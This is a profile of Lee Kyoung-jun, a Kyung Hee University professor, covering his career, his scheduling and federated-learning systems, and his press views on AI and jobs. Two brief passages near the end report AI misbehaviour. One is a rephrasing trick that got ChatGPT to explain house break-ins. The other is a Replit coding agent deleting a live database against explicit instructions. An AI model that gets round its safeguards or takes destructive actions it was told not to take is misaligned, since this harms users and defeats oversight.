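# Lee Kyoung-jun (이경전), professor of AI and business at Kyung Hee University: career, research and public views

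## Education, university posts, companies and public roles

Lee Kyoung-jun (이경전) is a South Korean professor of management and big data analytics at Kyung Hee University in Seoul. He trained as a management scientist and has built AI systems since the 1990s, first for industrial planning and later for online commerce. He has founded two companies and sat on government committees, and he comments on AI in the Korean press.

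Management science uses mathematical models to make an organisation's decisions. For a shipyard with a few docks and many ships on order, a management scientist writes down the choices (which ship goes into which dock, and when), the limits every plan must respect (dock space and delivery dates) and what makes one plan better than another, for instance fewer idle days. A computer then searches for a good schedule. There are usually far too many possible schedules to check one by one, so much of the skill lies in guiding the search, and this is where management science overlaps with AI. Lee's early publications, on a shipbuilding scheduler and a planner for apartment construction, fall in that overlap.

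### Name and sources

Lee's name appears in several English spellings, which complicates searches for Lee's work. Lee's papers use "Kyoung Jun Lee", while Kyung Hee University's research portal uses "Kyung Jun Lee". English-language news reports often print "Lee Kyung-jeon", which is closer to the Korean pronunciation, since "jun" would normally suggest a different syllable (준, not 전). South Korea's official system for writing Korean in Latin letters would give "I Gyeongjeon" for 이경전, but Koreans choose their own spellings, and most people with this surname write it "Lee".

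That profile also appears to include press items about other researchers who publish as K. J. Lee, such as reports from February 2026 on gastric cancer in older adults, gut bacteria and rice pollen. The university's own lists differ in places. The research portal lists five authors for a 2024 paper about personalised shopping services, while the department's staff page, Kyung Hee University's *이경전 교수* ("Professor Lee Kyoung-jun"), lists two.

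Most of the public information about the rest of Lee's career comes from short speaker biographies that event organisers publish. The fullest is the International Institute of Communications' *Kyoung Jun Lee (Dr)*, which appears to date from 2019 or 2020 because it describes a presidency for those years as current. *Kyoung Jun Lee*, from the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH Asia, dates from 2022. The two share whole sentences, so both probably draw on a text that Lee supplied, and a date that appears in both is only slightly more likely to be right.

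### Education

Lee took his first three degrees in management science at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology: a bachelor's in 1990, a master's in 1992 and a doctorate in 1995. Kyung Hee University describes the doctorate as one in engineering (공학박사), probably because management science was the subject and engineering the class of degree.

He then studied public administration at Seoul National University, where he earned a master's degree in 2001 and finished doctoral coursework in 2003. The International Institute of Communications and SIGGRAPH Asia both write in their speaker biographies that Lee "completed a MS and PhD course in Public Administration" in 2003, which English readers could easily mistake for a second doctorate. In Korean universities, completing a doctoral course (수료) means finishing the required classes, and the degree is awarded only after a dissertation.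 Lee's only doctorate is from KAIST, and it is the only degree listed on his department page.

Public administration was an unusual field for Lee to add, since he already had a doctorate and worked in industrial scheduling. But it fits his later public roles, nearly all of which concern how government agencies handle information.

### University posts

After his doctorate, Lee was a visiting scientist at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The International Institute of Communications dates the visit to 1995–96, while SIGGRAPH Asia, printing a later version of much the same text, gives 1996–97. Either would fit a doctorate finished in 1995. The change could equally be a correction or a slip.

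Lee was an assistant professor in the business school of Korea University, in Seoul, from 1999 to 2001, and a visiting assistant professor at Seoul National University's Graduate School of Public Administration from 2001 to 2003. Going by his degree dates, he was finishing a master's at another university while he taught at Korea University, and then taught in the same field in which he was completing doctoral coursework.

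The published biographies do not include the year Lee joined Kyung Hee. His post at Seoul National University ended in 2003, so a reasonable guess is that he moved that year or soon after. In September 2009 he began what was apparently a year's sabbatical in the United States. He was a visiting professor first at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, until January 2010, and then at the University of California, Berkeley, from February to August.

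Lee is a member of Kyung Hee's business school and heads a graduate department, 빅데이터응용학과 (literally "department of big data applications"). Its English name is "Department of Big Data Analytics", as used in the student profiles in Kyung Hee University's *People*. The university lists his specialism as artificial intelligence and his research areas as AI applications, AI platforms, AI-based start-ups and systems for AI governance. The research portal lists three papers from 2025, including one on a model that automatically categorises national public policies, a subject that combines his two fields of training.

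His job title varies between biographies. The International Institute of Communications calls him a professor of information systems, and SIGGRAPH Asia calls him a professor of big data analytics. The World Governments Summit, an annual meeting in Dubai, calls him a professor of "AI & Business" on an undated page titled *Kyoung Jun Lee*. These may be the same job, since all three biographies place him at the same university. The titles probably differ because business schools have changed what they call this kind of work.

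### Companies, institutes and learned societies

Lee founded two companies, Benple and Allwinware. SIGGRAPH Asia describes Benple as a company based on AI and the internet of things, which refers to ordinary objects fitted with sensors and network connections. Some of Lee's academic work from the 2010s was on related topics. A 2016 paper on his department page is about how near field communication, the short-range radio link used in tap-to-pay cards and phones, affected visitors' behavior at an Expo. It is unclear whether Benple had any part in that work.

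The same biography describes Allwinware as a "patent-based e-commerce company", which presumably means that its business was built on patented methods of selling online. Lee was working on electronic commerce by 2000, when he co-wrote a paper on software agents that negotiate purchases under a time limit. The biographies record that Lee founded both companies, but they give no founding dates, customers or revenue and don't state whether either company still operates.

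Lee directed Kyung Hee's Humanitas Big Data Research Center, which appears in his biographies from around 2019 and from 2022. The earlier biography also lists him as director of the International Centre for Electronic Commerce, but the later one does not. By 2022 he was also directing the User Centric AI Institute at Harex InfoTech, a Korean payments company, while remaining a professor. The company post seems to matter to how he presents himself, since his headline title at the World Governments Summit includes the institute but not the Kyung Hee centre.

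Lee was president of the Korean Intelligent Information Systems Society in 2017 and, according to the International Institute of Communications, of the Korean Association for Business Communication in 2019–2020. According to the biographies, he also received awards for AI systems in practical use from the main US-based AI society in 1995, 1997 and 2020.

### Government and advisory roles

The evidence for Lee's public roles is weaker than the evidence for the university post. The roles are listed in the speaker biographies but not on Kyung Hee's department page. The claims are specific and would be easy to disprove, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but they are Lee's own account as organisers printed it.

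The International Institute of Communications lists three:

- Lee was a member of the Government 3.0 Committee and chaired its committee on information sharing and collaboration. Government 3.0 was the programme of President Park Geun-hye's administration (2013–17) for opening public data and getting agencies to work from shared information. The committee's job was to steer and coordinate, while the ministries carried out the changes. Going by its name, Lee's part dealt with agencies that kept data to themselves.
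- He headed the division for the internet of things in a public-private partnership on e-government, meaning the delivery of public services through digital systems. This was also Benple's line of business.
- He was a member of the "Strategic Committee for Fourth Industrial Revolution". The phrase was the usual Korean label in those years for the economic changes expected from AI, data and connected devices.

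The last of these titles could refer to either of two committees. South Korea had a strategy committee of roughly this name under its finance minister in early 2017, and a new government created a better-known presidential committee on the same theme later that year. The English wording fits the strategy committee better, but translations of Korean committee names are loose and the biography gives no dates. Either committee dealt with national policy across several ministries, so as a member Lee would have advised and helped coordinate policy but had no executive power of his own.

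Lee received a presidential award in 2018 for contributions to e-government. SIGGRAPH Asia and the World Governments Summit both give the year, while the International Institute of Communications mentions the award without a year. None of the three says which project or service the award was for, but his committee work seems the most likely reason.

Lee's most recent dated public role was helping to select promising start-ups. In 2020 he helped choose the "Korea AI Start-up 25", and in 2021 and 2022 he chaired the selection committee for the larger "Korea AI Start-up 100". SIGGRAPH Asia gives neither the organiser nor the criteria, so it is hard to know how much a place on the list was worth to a company. The role does show that by then others in the Korean AI business trusted Lee, who had already founded two companies, to judge new ones.

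### The Yeouido Institute offer of June 2020

In 2020 Kim Jong-in, then the interim leader of the conservative United Future Party, offered Lee the job of heading the party's think tank, the Yeouido Institute. Kim withdrew the offer on 11 June, after the press reported on a Facebook post that Lee had written two months earlier.

The Facebook post concerned the Sewol, a ferry that sank in April 2014, killing more than 300 people, most of them high school students. During the April 2020 general election campaign, Cha Myung-jin, a party candidate, implied in a televised debate that bereaved relatives had had improper relations with volunteers in a protest tent. The party expelled Cha, but a court suspended the expulsion, so he stood and lost. Lee wrote his post on 10 April, five days before the vote, according to Kim Ga-yeon's article *Kim Jong-in Stumbles Again Due to Cha Myung-jin's 'Sewol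 Ferry Remarks' Fallout*. He shared an article about the alleged incident, called it brave, and expressed anger that such a thing could happen at a place of mourning. He also wrote that the public was coming to see that Cha's remark had not been reckless, according to Han Seung-gon's article *"Sewol Ferry Bereaved Families' Tent" Kim Jong-in Withdraws Professor Lee Kyung-jeon's Recruitment*.

Kim's reason was that someone at the centre of such a controversy should not represent the party's research institute. He said that he had approached Lee purely as an AI expert and had not known about the post. The offer was especially awkward for Kim, who had run the party's election campaign and pushed for Cha's expulsion. His statements about the vetting are hard to reconcile. He told the news agency Yonhap that there had been no confusion in the process, but told reporters the same day that there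 had been no time to check.

Lee said his post was meant to caution against treating Cha's remarks as so immoral that some truths would be lost from view. Han reports in *Kim Jong-in Withdraws Recruitment of AI Expert Professor Lee Kyung-jeon* that Lee also wrote about the job on Facebook. He said that people who liked him had told him to try it, people who loved him had told him not to, and he had decided to listen to the second group. That reads as though Lee had turned the job down. By Kim's account, Kim had already cancelled the offer by text message that morning, and Lee had replied to accept the cancellation.

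## AI systems from shipyard scheduling to personalised shopping

Lee's earliest systems were expert systems, programs that follow rules developers write from a specialist's knowledge. His recent ones learn patterns from records of past purchases. In a July 2026 column for the *Electronic Times*, he described AI systems he had helped develop over 35 years, which puts the start at about 1991, when the shipyard project began.

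### Constraint-based scheduling

Constraint-based scheduling builds a plan one decision at a time and drops a partial plan as soon as it breaks a constraint, a limit that every plan must respect. This saves the computer from checking the many complete plans that start with the same mistake.

In an invented example, a shipyard has to assemble three blocks (large hull sections) in two work bays. Each bay holds one block at a time, and block C fits only in bay 1.

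| Block | Days of work | Deadline (end of day) | Possible bays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 1 or 2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1 only |

If the program takes the blocks in order and gives each one the first free bay, A goes into bay 1 for days 1–3 and B into bay 2 for days 1–4. C has to wait for bay 1, so it starts on day 4 and finishes on day 8, a day late. The program then backtracks, undoing a recent decision and trying another. Moving B doesn't help, because A still occupies bay 1 until the end of day 3. The program therefore goes back to A and puts it in bay 2. If B then takes bay 1, C finishes even later. But if B follows A in bay 2, B runs from day 4 to day 7, just in time, and C has bay 1 to itself.

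Daewoo Shipbuilding faced this kind of scheduling problem, with 400 to 500 blocks per ship. *DAS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 1995) describes the scheduling system that KAIST and Daewoo developed for it from 1991 to 1993 and launched in January 1994. Daewoo had already tried several project-management programs without success. None of them could plan floor space, which the yard often ran short of.

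DAS had two layers. The upper layer decided the order in which a single giant crane placed blocks in the dock, one at a time, and that order gave each block a due date. Each assembly shop had its own scheduler, which tried to meet those dates with the space and workers available. If a shop couldn't finish a block in time, its scheduler reported the problem to the upper layer, and the yard either changed the date or used overtime.

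For the dock, the team devised a method that they called constraint-directed graph search. It works as follows:

1. Choose the first block to lay, from the few positions in the hull where construction can start.
2. List every block that would touch the blocks already in place.
3. Remove those that break a technical constraint. In the middle of the ship, for example, the bottom has to come before the internal walls, then the sides, then the deck.
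4. From the rest, pick the best block, judging by how busy the assembly shops would be and how early the dock could start on it.
5. Repeat until the ship is complete. If no block survives step 3, take out the last one and try another.

In the team's example, three blocks are in place and ten others touch them, but only two of the ten meet the constraints. The search stops at the first complete sequence it finds, which is workable and probably good but may not be the best.

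Lee's doctoral dissertation was on another part of the problem, spatial scheduling, which means deciding where each block goes on the shop floor as well as when. Real work areas hold several blocks of awkward shapes at once. For a new block *a*, the program works out the set of positions where *a* would not overlap the blocks already there, *B*, and the set where it would stay inside the work area, *W*. The usable positions are those in both sets:

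S(a | B, W) = S(a | B) ∩ S(a | W)

There are infinitely many such positions, so the program tries only the corners of the usable region. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss the best position but found that it worked well in practice. An earlier attempt at Daewoo had treated every block as a rectangle, and the yard's schedulers rejected it because it wasted too much space. DAS used polygons, which the schedulers accepted.

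When a block doesn't fit, DAS first tries rearranging the blocks on the floor and changes their dates only if that fails, because delays cost money and rearranging usually doesn't. Its default target is to finish each block one day before the deadline, so that finished blocks don't pile up. In the invented example, this rule would put C in bay 1 for days 2–6.

DAS also included a small neural network, a program that learns from past examples, to estimate how many hours of welding a block would need. According to the team, the network clearly beat the formula the yard had used for years.

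The first prototypes needed design data that Daewoo did not have, so in the second year the team cut the systems down to run on the available data. The whole project cost about $834,000. Daewoo expected a benefit of about $4 million a year, which would repay the cost in less than three months. That figure depends on the company's estimate that DAS accounted for 30% of a 15% yearly gain in production productivity and half of the gain in planning productivity. There was no comparable yard without DAS to check this against. Daewoo's daily use of the system and the follow-up project under way by 1995 are better evidence of its value. In 1998 Jeong Seung Lee and Jae Kyu Lee were still working on how to coordinate the separate assembly-shop schedulers, so the two-layer design had evidently left some of that problem unsolved.

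### Case-based planning

Construction planners usually adapt the schedule of a similar earlier project, and case-based planning automates this. Hyundai Engineering and Construction and KAIST used the method in FASTrak-APT, a planner for apartment buildings, which Lee, Kim and colleagues describe in *Case and Constraint-Based Apartment Construction Project Planning System* (1997). FASTrak-APT produces a project network, which lists all the activities in a project and the order in which they have to happen.

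A Korean conference paper from 1996, apparently on the design of the same system, describes the steps. Each stored case consists of a description of a past project and its network. The program finds the case most similar to the new project, adds or deletes activities, corrects their order and then adjusts the plan to the user's requirements.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the closest past project is a 15-storey building and the new one has 20 storeys. The program copies the old network and adds activities for five more floors. Roof work still begins after floor 15, which violates the constraint that the roof follows the top floor, so the program moves it to after floor 20.

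This repair step is the main reason for combining cases with constraints. Kim and Lee (2004), in *Criteria of good project network generator and its fulfillment*, argue that past cases alone are not enough to produce a proper network for a new project. If a program used only constraints, someone would have to write down everything planners know, including habits they have never put into words. Having both also lets developers check one against the other. If a past schedule breaks a rule, either the schedule was unusual or the rule is wrong. Human planners also make decisions that fill gaps in incomplete cases.

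In *Case- and Constraint-Based Project Planning for Apartment Construction*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (1998) reported that the system "drastically reduced" the time and effort of initial planning and made plans more complete. They also hoped it would help Hyundai win contracts.

### Offers that expire

*Time-bound negotiation framework for electronic commerce agents* (2000), a paper Lee co-wrote, concerns software agents that bargain for a buyer or a seller. In the framework, a message can include a commitment duration, the length of time the sender will stand by it.

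For example, suppose a factory has one free production slot and its agent offers it to a customer. If the offer isn't binding, the factory may sell the slot to someone else while the customer is deciding. If it binds until the customer answers, the factory may hold the slot for a customer who never replies. An offer that expires at noon is a compromise, because the customer can rely on it until then and the factory can sell the slot elsewhere afterwards.

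The framework formally compares three protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging messages, called "nothing-guaranteed", "acceptance-guaranteed" and "finite-time guarantee". Judging by their names, they correspond to the three situations above. An expiry time also gives the two sides something else to bargain over. A buyer would like a long one, to collect rival offers, while a seller with limited capacity would like a short one. The framework leaves that strategy to each agent.

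In *A Time-Bound Framework for Negotiation and Decision Making of Virtual Manufacturing Enterprise*, Lee, Chang and colleagues extended the idea to manufacturing, where available capacity keeps changing. This connects with Lee's earlier work on scheduling, since a sales agent needs a schedule to determine what it can promise and for how long.

### Personalised shopping without pooling data

General Commerce Intelligence predicts what a customer will buy next and serves many merchants at once. A small shop usually has too few sales records to train a good model alone, and it may not want to give them to a large platform. In *General Commerce Intelligence* (2024), Lee, Jeong and colleagues tried to give such shops a shared model while letting each keep its own records. They built it for a platform run by Harex InfoTech, the payments company where Lee directs an institute.

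Shops number their products differently, so the model works from the names of products and merchants. It splits each name into words, which lets it connect items that are similar but not identical. For example, a seafood pizza and a cheese pizza from a merchant called Pizzaya each have three words (merchant, topping and "pizza"). They share two of the four different words between them, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. On data from a food-delivery app, splitting names raised the hit rate, the share of test purchases in which the model's ten suggestions included the item bought, from 2.2% to 7.3%.

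The merchants train a shared model by federated learning, without sharing their raw data. Each merchant's server trains a copy of the model on its own data and uploads the resulting numbers, called weights, to a central server. The central server averages the weights and sends the result back, and the process repeats.

In the "glocal" (global and local) version, merchants share only the middle of the model. They keep private the first layers, which turn words into numbers, and the last layer, which turns numbers back into words. The sizes of these outer layers depend on how many different words a merchant uses, so ordinary averaging would not work on them. The shared part has 331,264 weights, which is about 70% of the model for one fried-chicken dataset in the test but only 4% for one delivery-app dataset, which had a far larger vocabulary.

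The data came from Ulsan Pedal, a delivery app run by the city of Ulsan, and from the fried-chicken chain Genesis BBQ. The researchers split each source in two to make four "clients", with about 20,000 to 34,000 entries each after processing. They compared glocal training with two baselines, a model trained only on the client's own data and a model trained on everyone's data together. The hit rates were:

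| Training method | BBQ 1 | BBQ 2 | Ulsan Pedal 1 | Ulsan Pedal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 44.3% | 45.5% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Glocal federated | 47.8% | 52.2% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| All data together | 42.5% | 40.4% | 9.7% | 9.9% |

Glocal training did best for all four clients, beating training on each client's own data alone by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. Surprisingly, pooling all the data did worst. Lee and colleagues think the businesses differ too much for simple pooling to help, and they saw signs that the pooled model was memorising its training data. A larger or better-tuned pooled model might have done well, however.

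The test also doesn't show how well the method works among independent companies, because the four clients represented only two businesses and one research team had the data from both. Nor did it compare the method with simply suggesting the ten best-selling items, which could do quite well at a fried-chicken chain with a short menu.

The researchers also report that 1,891 of Ulsan Pedal's 29,933 orders (6.32%) between July 2022 and June 2023 came through AI recommendations. They compare this with a figure of about 5% for the accuracy of Amazon's predictions, but the two measure different things. Some of those customers would probably have ordered the same meal without a recommendation, so the 6.32% figure doesn't show how many extra sales the system produced. Some of the orders may also predate the federated version, which the team deployed only in the project's third year.

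The model sometimes generates names of products that don't exist, and the researchers offer these to merchants as ideas. One was "Rose Sauce Fried Chicken Set", which Genesis BBQ launched in April 2022.

### What keeping data local protects

With federated learning, a break-in at the central server would not directly expose anyone's receipts, and merchants don't see each other's sales. The glocal version also keeps each merchant's word list private. The researchers left customer IDs out of the training data as well.

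But the shared weights still contain traces of the training data. Someone who can inspect them can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in that data, or even reconstruct parts of it. Two common defences are differential privacy, which adds random noise, and secure aggregation, which lets the central server see only the combined result, but Lee and colleagues describe neither. Keeping the word lists private would make such an attack harder, though they did not test by how much.

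Harex, the platform's operator, already keeps receipts from its own payment service, so federated learning can't hide those records from it. The technique most clearly protects competing merchants' data from one another. Shoppers gain less protection, because each merchant can still use its own sales records in any lawful way.

### Digital Me and user-centric AI

Digital Me is Lee's name for a service that tracks a person's health, finances or state of mind and suggests improvements. Lee and his colleagues designed a five-step structure for it called AMPER: aim, measure, predict, evaluate, recommend. A student's aim, for example, might be a certain exam score. The program would measure the student's current level, predict the score on exam day, evaluate how far that score falls short of the aim and recommend what to practise.

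Kyung Hee University's research portal lists a 2025 conference paper that Lee wrote with B. Jeong, Y. Kim and S. Kim, *Towards Minimally Domain-Dependent and Privacy-Preserving Architecture and Algorithms for Digital Me Services*. "Minimally domain-dependent" means much the same design should work in different fields. The experiments use data from education (EdNet, a large collection of students' activity on a tutoring service) and medicine (MIMIC-III, which contains anonymised records of intensive-care patients).

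The published result comes from Lee and colleagues' 2024 paper summarising their AMPER work on the same two datasets. They used personalised federated learning, which gives each party its own version of the shared model, and report 31.37% better performance than with a model trained on local data alone. They don't say there what they measured or what the starting score was, so it is hard to know how large the improvement is in practice. Because both datasets are records of past events, researchers can use them to test the "predict" step but not to find out whether a person who followed the recommendations would learn more or become healthier.

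The 2024 paper also contains the clearest definition of "user-centric AI", the phrase in the name of Lee's institute at Harex. It has three parts:

- The provider should pursue user-centred goals as far as possible while staying in business.
- Data and services should be arranged for the user's convenience and benefit, rather than the provider's.
- The privacy of individuals and business users should have as much protection as possible.

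"User" here includes merchants as well as shoppers, and their interests can conflict. One of the services the team derived from General Commerce Intelligence reverses the recommendations to show a merchant which customers to target, which helps the merchant but isn't always welcome to the customer. The definition doesn't specify whose interests come first, and "as possible" can be interpreted broadly, so it works better as a statement of aims than as a standard for judging a system.

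### Awards, authorship and AI governance

Lee's biographies mention three awards for AI systems in practical use. These are Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI) awards, which several systems usually win each year. The 1995 and 1997 awards match DAS and FASTrak-APT, which Lee and his co-authors presented at the IAAI conferences of those years. The system behind the 2020 award is harder to identify, since Kyung Hee University's department page lists none of Lee's main publications from around that year. It was not General Commerce Intelligence, which was published in 2024 in the "Deployed Applications" track of the AAAI proceedings.

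Teams built these systems. Lee is the first of nine authors on the conference version of DAS (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 1995) and the second of nine on the magazine version, after Jae Kyu Lee of KAIST. The 1997 FASTrak-APT paper has eight authors. The department page shortens these author lists, as it does for General Commerce Intelligence, and some of the names are wrong. For DAS, it credits Lee and "Y. S. Chang", who is not an author of either version.

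The same page lists "AI governance systems" among Lee's research fields, but none of his six main papers there is about governance. The closest matches on the research portal are two 2025 papers, the one on classifying public policies and another by Yoo, Lee and Park on using deep learning to remove malicious comments. Both are about using AI to help run a government or an online forum. Neither title suggests work on rules and oversight for AI itself, which is what "AI governance" more often means.

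## Books, press commentary and arguments about AI

Lee's first books were about selling online. His chapter on AI for general readers came out in 2022, and he has since argued in the press about who will win the AI race, what AI will do to jobs and how firms should use it.

### Books

The titles below are in English translation, and the list may be incomplete, especially after 2008.

| Year | Book | Lee's part |
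|---|---|---|
| 1999 (2nd edition), 2006 (4th) | *Principles of Electronic Commerce* | Co-editor |
| 2000 | *Electronic Commerce and Channel Revolution* | Co-editor |
| 2000 | *Infomediation and Electronic Commerce*, the Korean edition of *Net Worth* | Translator |
| 2001 | *Internet Business Models and Strategies* | Co-translator |
| 2004 | *Management Information Systems* | Co-author |
| 2004 | *e-Business Dictionary* | Author |
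| 2006 | *Ubiquitous Paradigm and u-Society* | Co-author |
| 2008 | *We Are Going to Microsociety* | Co-author |
| 2022 | *Seven Tech* | Author of the AI chapter |

In *Net Worth*, the consultants John Hagel III and Marc Singer predicted a new kind of company, the infomediary, which would hold customers' personal data and bargain with sellers on their behalf. That is close to what Lee now calls user-centric AI, though he may not have got the idea from the book. The other translation is about business models, which describe who pays whom for what and why a product or service can sustain itself.

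Judging by their titles, the 2006 and 2008 books were more about society than business. "Ubiquitous", often shortened to "u-", was a Korean policy slogan at the time for putting computers and wireless links in everyday places.

*Seven Tech* is a guide to seven technologies, from cloud computing to the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), for readers hoping to profit from them. The motivational speaker Kim Mi-kyung planned the book and eight specialists each wrote a chapter, according to the book's page at the bookseller Librairie Coréenne. The publisher introduces Lee as someone who dispels misconceptions about AI.

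### Talks, columns and forecasts

In April 2020 Lee and Scott Orrantia, a member of Asia Society Korea's programme committee, discussed how AI could improve life economically and socially. Asia Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records their conversation. Lee made his best-known forecast in a column in about 2017, when he said he wouldn't invest in AI speakers, the voice-controlled loudspeakers that Korean phone companies had recently begun to sell.

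The evidence for that column is Lee's own recollection, at a roundtable with editors of the business daily *Asia Economy* on 9 February 2023. The reporter Yuri Choi wrote up the conversation in *New Industries Emerge with Chat GPT... Aim for the 'Next Google'*. The English version is partly a machine translation, so its exact wording may not be Lee's. He said he had expected the speakers to fail because they couldn't hold a real conversation. Interest in them had faded by 2023, and the editors asked whether the same would happen to ChatGPT. Lee thought not, because ChatGPT could hold a real conversation.

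Lee accepted that ChatGPT made mistakes but thought people would use it anyway, since they could point out an error and continue the conversation. He compared the moment to the early days of search engines, when Yahoo was new and nobody knew which company would dominate the market as Google later did. Part of his evidence was an acquaintance who would gladly pay $20 a month for ChatGPT. That anecdote was weak evidence, but his forecast was right, and ChatGPT went on to attract hundreds of millions of weekly users.

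Six days after the roundtable, Lee joined a panel in Dubai on AI in government services, with speakers from the OECD and the consultancy Ernst & Young, according to the World Governments Summit. The headline of his 12 July 2026 column in the *Electronic Times* recommends using AI to generate revenue rather than cut costs.

The interview and the column contain four arguments, discussed separately below. Unless a critic is named, the objections don't come from a published exchange with Lee, so he has had no chance to answer them.

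### Published methods and the role of management

Lee argued at the roundtable that AI researchers publish their methods, so every company has access to the same technology and management determines which companies succeed. He cited *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He said that Naver, South Korea's largest search company, had built its own large language model by following published papers.

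Lee cited Google as an example of poor management. The company had the technology early, but he thought it held back because it feared a chatbot would take business from its search engine. When Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer and the company's share price fell, he again blamed management and said the technology was not inferior. He suggested that Naver, which also has a search business to protect, might need to spin off a company to compete with its headquarters.

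He made a similar point about Cyworld, a Korean social network that belonged to the SK Group. As Choi reports, Lee said Cyworld was slow to release an iPhone app because KT, a competitor, had brought the iPhone to Korea. Cyworld lost its place on smartphones and eventually disappeared. In Lee's view, it gave up a chance to become a global service like Facebook to avoid an immediate loss.

The claim about open methods was a fair description of the field in early 2023. In 2022, OpenAI published a paper on using human ratings to train a model to follow instructions, the technique that Lee credited at the roundtable for much of ChatGPT's improvement. But about five weeks after the roundtable, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, design, training data and training method. The company cited competition and safety. Other leading developers have also withheld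 many such details.

Secrecy hasn't stopped others from following the leaders. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, along with a paper explaining how it was made. The model came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. Lee's premise therefore still holds for a company that wants to be a few steps behind the leaders, but it is much weaker for one that wants to overtake them, as he advised Korean firms to do.

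Companies can read the same papers and still not have the same technology, because training a large model takes chips, data and experienced staff, and some companies have far more of these than others. Lee partly conceded this when the editors asked whether Korean AI would fall behind because Korean has so few speakers. He said it could, but that translation would also improve.

Lee could reply that buying chips and hiring researchers are management decisions, but if "management" covers nearly everything a company does, his argument gives Naver very little guidance. The narrower claim that a company with the technology can still lose through caution is more useful, and Google's later history fits it fairly well. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released its Gemini models that December, without the kind of spin-off Lee had suggested for Naver. It already had the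 researchers and the chips, so it may have mainly needed to change its priorities.

### Automation and jobs

When the editors asked how soon ChatGPT would replace novelists and journalists, Lee said that an article a person produces for 1 million won (about $800 at the time) might cost 100,000 won with AI. He argued that lower costs can enlarge a market and make new products possible. He imagined a newspaper that would put cameras in Chungmuro, a district of central Seoul, and collect stories from the street. He rejected the claim that AI eliminates jobs, saying that industries and services nobody has thought of yet will appear.

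The same argument appears in *Seven Tech*. A passage on pages 84–87, probably Lee's since it falls where the AI chapter should be, gives data labelling as an example of new work. Data labellers mark up examples for AI systems to learn from, such as by outlining the dog in each of thousands of photographs. AI created this job but can also take over parts of it, so it may not last.

Whether cheaper production preserves jobs depends on how much demand grows. Suppose a newspaper's ten writers produce ten articles a day. If Lee's tenfold saving comes entirely from less human work, one writer can now produce all ten articles, and the paper needs all ten writers only if it can sell a hundred articles a day. Demand might grow that much for something people have always wanted more of but couldn't afford. That seems unlikely for news articles, since readers don't have ten times as much time to read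 them.

Most of the new work would therefore have to come from new products, like the street newspaper. In Project Syndicate's interview *Keun Lee Says More…* (2023), the economist Keun Lee of Seoul National University says that new products tend to raise employment overall, while new ways of making existing products have less certain effects. Keun Lee expects generative AI to bring many new products, and thinks fears of long-term mass unemployment are probably overblown. This is the best support for Lee Kyoung-jun's conclusion, although it too is a forecast.

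Lee's flat denial is stronger than his own examples support. He said at the same roundtable that people who draw simple backgrounds would no longer be needed, and that a media company in a crowded market with no room to expand had no future. He presumably meant that AI won't reduce the total number of jobs, which could be true even if many people lose theirs. Chang Joong-ho, a professor at the Seoul business school aSSIST, made the same argument with that qualification in The Korea Times' *AI experts see innovation as key to counter AI's threats* (2023). He pointed out that the industrial revolution took away farming jobs while industry as a whole expanded, and expected "temporary hardships" this time as well.

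The hardship seems to have started with young people. Ji-yeon Jang of the Korea Labor Institute, writing under the government that took office in June 2025, describes a severe employment crisis among the young. Korean companies that expect AI to advance are hiring fewer new workers. This can happen before AI can do the work, because a firm that expects to need fewer staff in three years has a reason not to recruit now. Anyone who looks only for layoffs could easily miss it.

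Jang's account is compatible with Lee's long-run claim. Jang thinks AI may eventually help South Korea, whose workforce is ageing, by letting fewer workers produce more. But Jang also says that young people's shortage of jobs needs attention now regardless, and calls for training and for policies that make it easier for them to take risks. Lee's answer at the roundtable didn't address who loses out in the meantime. For example, a 25-year-old illustrator who can't find a first job would gain little from an industry that starts hiring ten years later.

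### Markets, democracy and the rule of law

The editors also asked whether AI would lead to robots that recognise voices and movement. Lee said it would, and that robots might even make other robots. But he said companies have to concentrate on products they can sell now, and that this makes new technology contribute to human welfare. He expected technology to keep developing in that direction as long as South Korea keeps its market economy, democracy and rule of law.

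The reasoning is that people pay for what helps them, so a company that wants to stay in business has to make helpful things. This works best when the buyer is the only person affected. In Lee's example of the street newspaper, readers would pay for the stories, but passers-by would be filmed without their consent. The market gives the newspaper no reason to consider them, but South Korea's privacy law allows fixed cameras in public places only for certain purposes, such as preventing crime.

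Accidents are a different problem, because the company doesn't want them either. In 2021 the Korean chatbot Iluda produced abusive language, and its developer suspended it within weeks of launch after the public objected. In a way, Lee's system worked, but the correction came after the harm, so this approach is less suited to an AI that could do serious damage on its first day.

Markets and laws also work on people and companies, and relying on them assumes that a company can make its product behave as intended. Lee described a case where a user could get around a safeguard by rephrasing the question, though he told it as a curiosity about how humanlike ChatGPT's conversation was. ChatGPT would refuse to explain how to break into someone's house, he said, but would give the method to a user who asked how to protect their own house from a break-in.

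More recent AI systems can take actions as well as answer questions, so their mistakes can do more harm. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit apologised afterwards. It had a strong commercial incentive to prevent such failures, but it had no reliable way to make the agent obey.

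Lee could answer that the rule of law includes passing new laws when the old ones are inadequate, and South Korea has done this. In 2024, it made even viewing sexually explicit deepfakes a crime, after users of the messaging service Telegram had used AI to make such images, mostly of underage girls. Its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026.

The Act shows how much of the argument depends on the details of the law. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, identifies several weaknesses:

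- The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would mean little to a medium-sized or large company. The European Union's AI law allows fines of up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.
- The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.
- The Act has special duties for "high-impact" AI systems, but it is still unclear which systems those are.
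- It requires a label on AI-generated images but doesn't protect the people in them. When xAI's model Grok was turning ordinary photographs into sexual ones in January 2026, the Act would only have required a watermark and allowed a fine for leaving it out.

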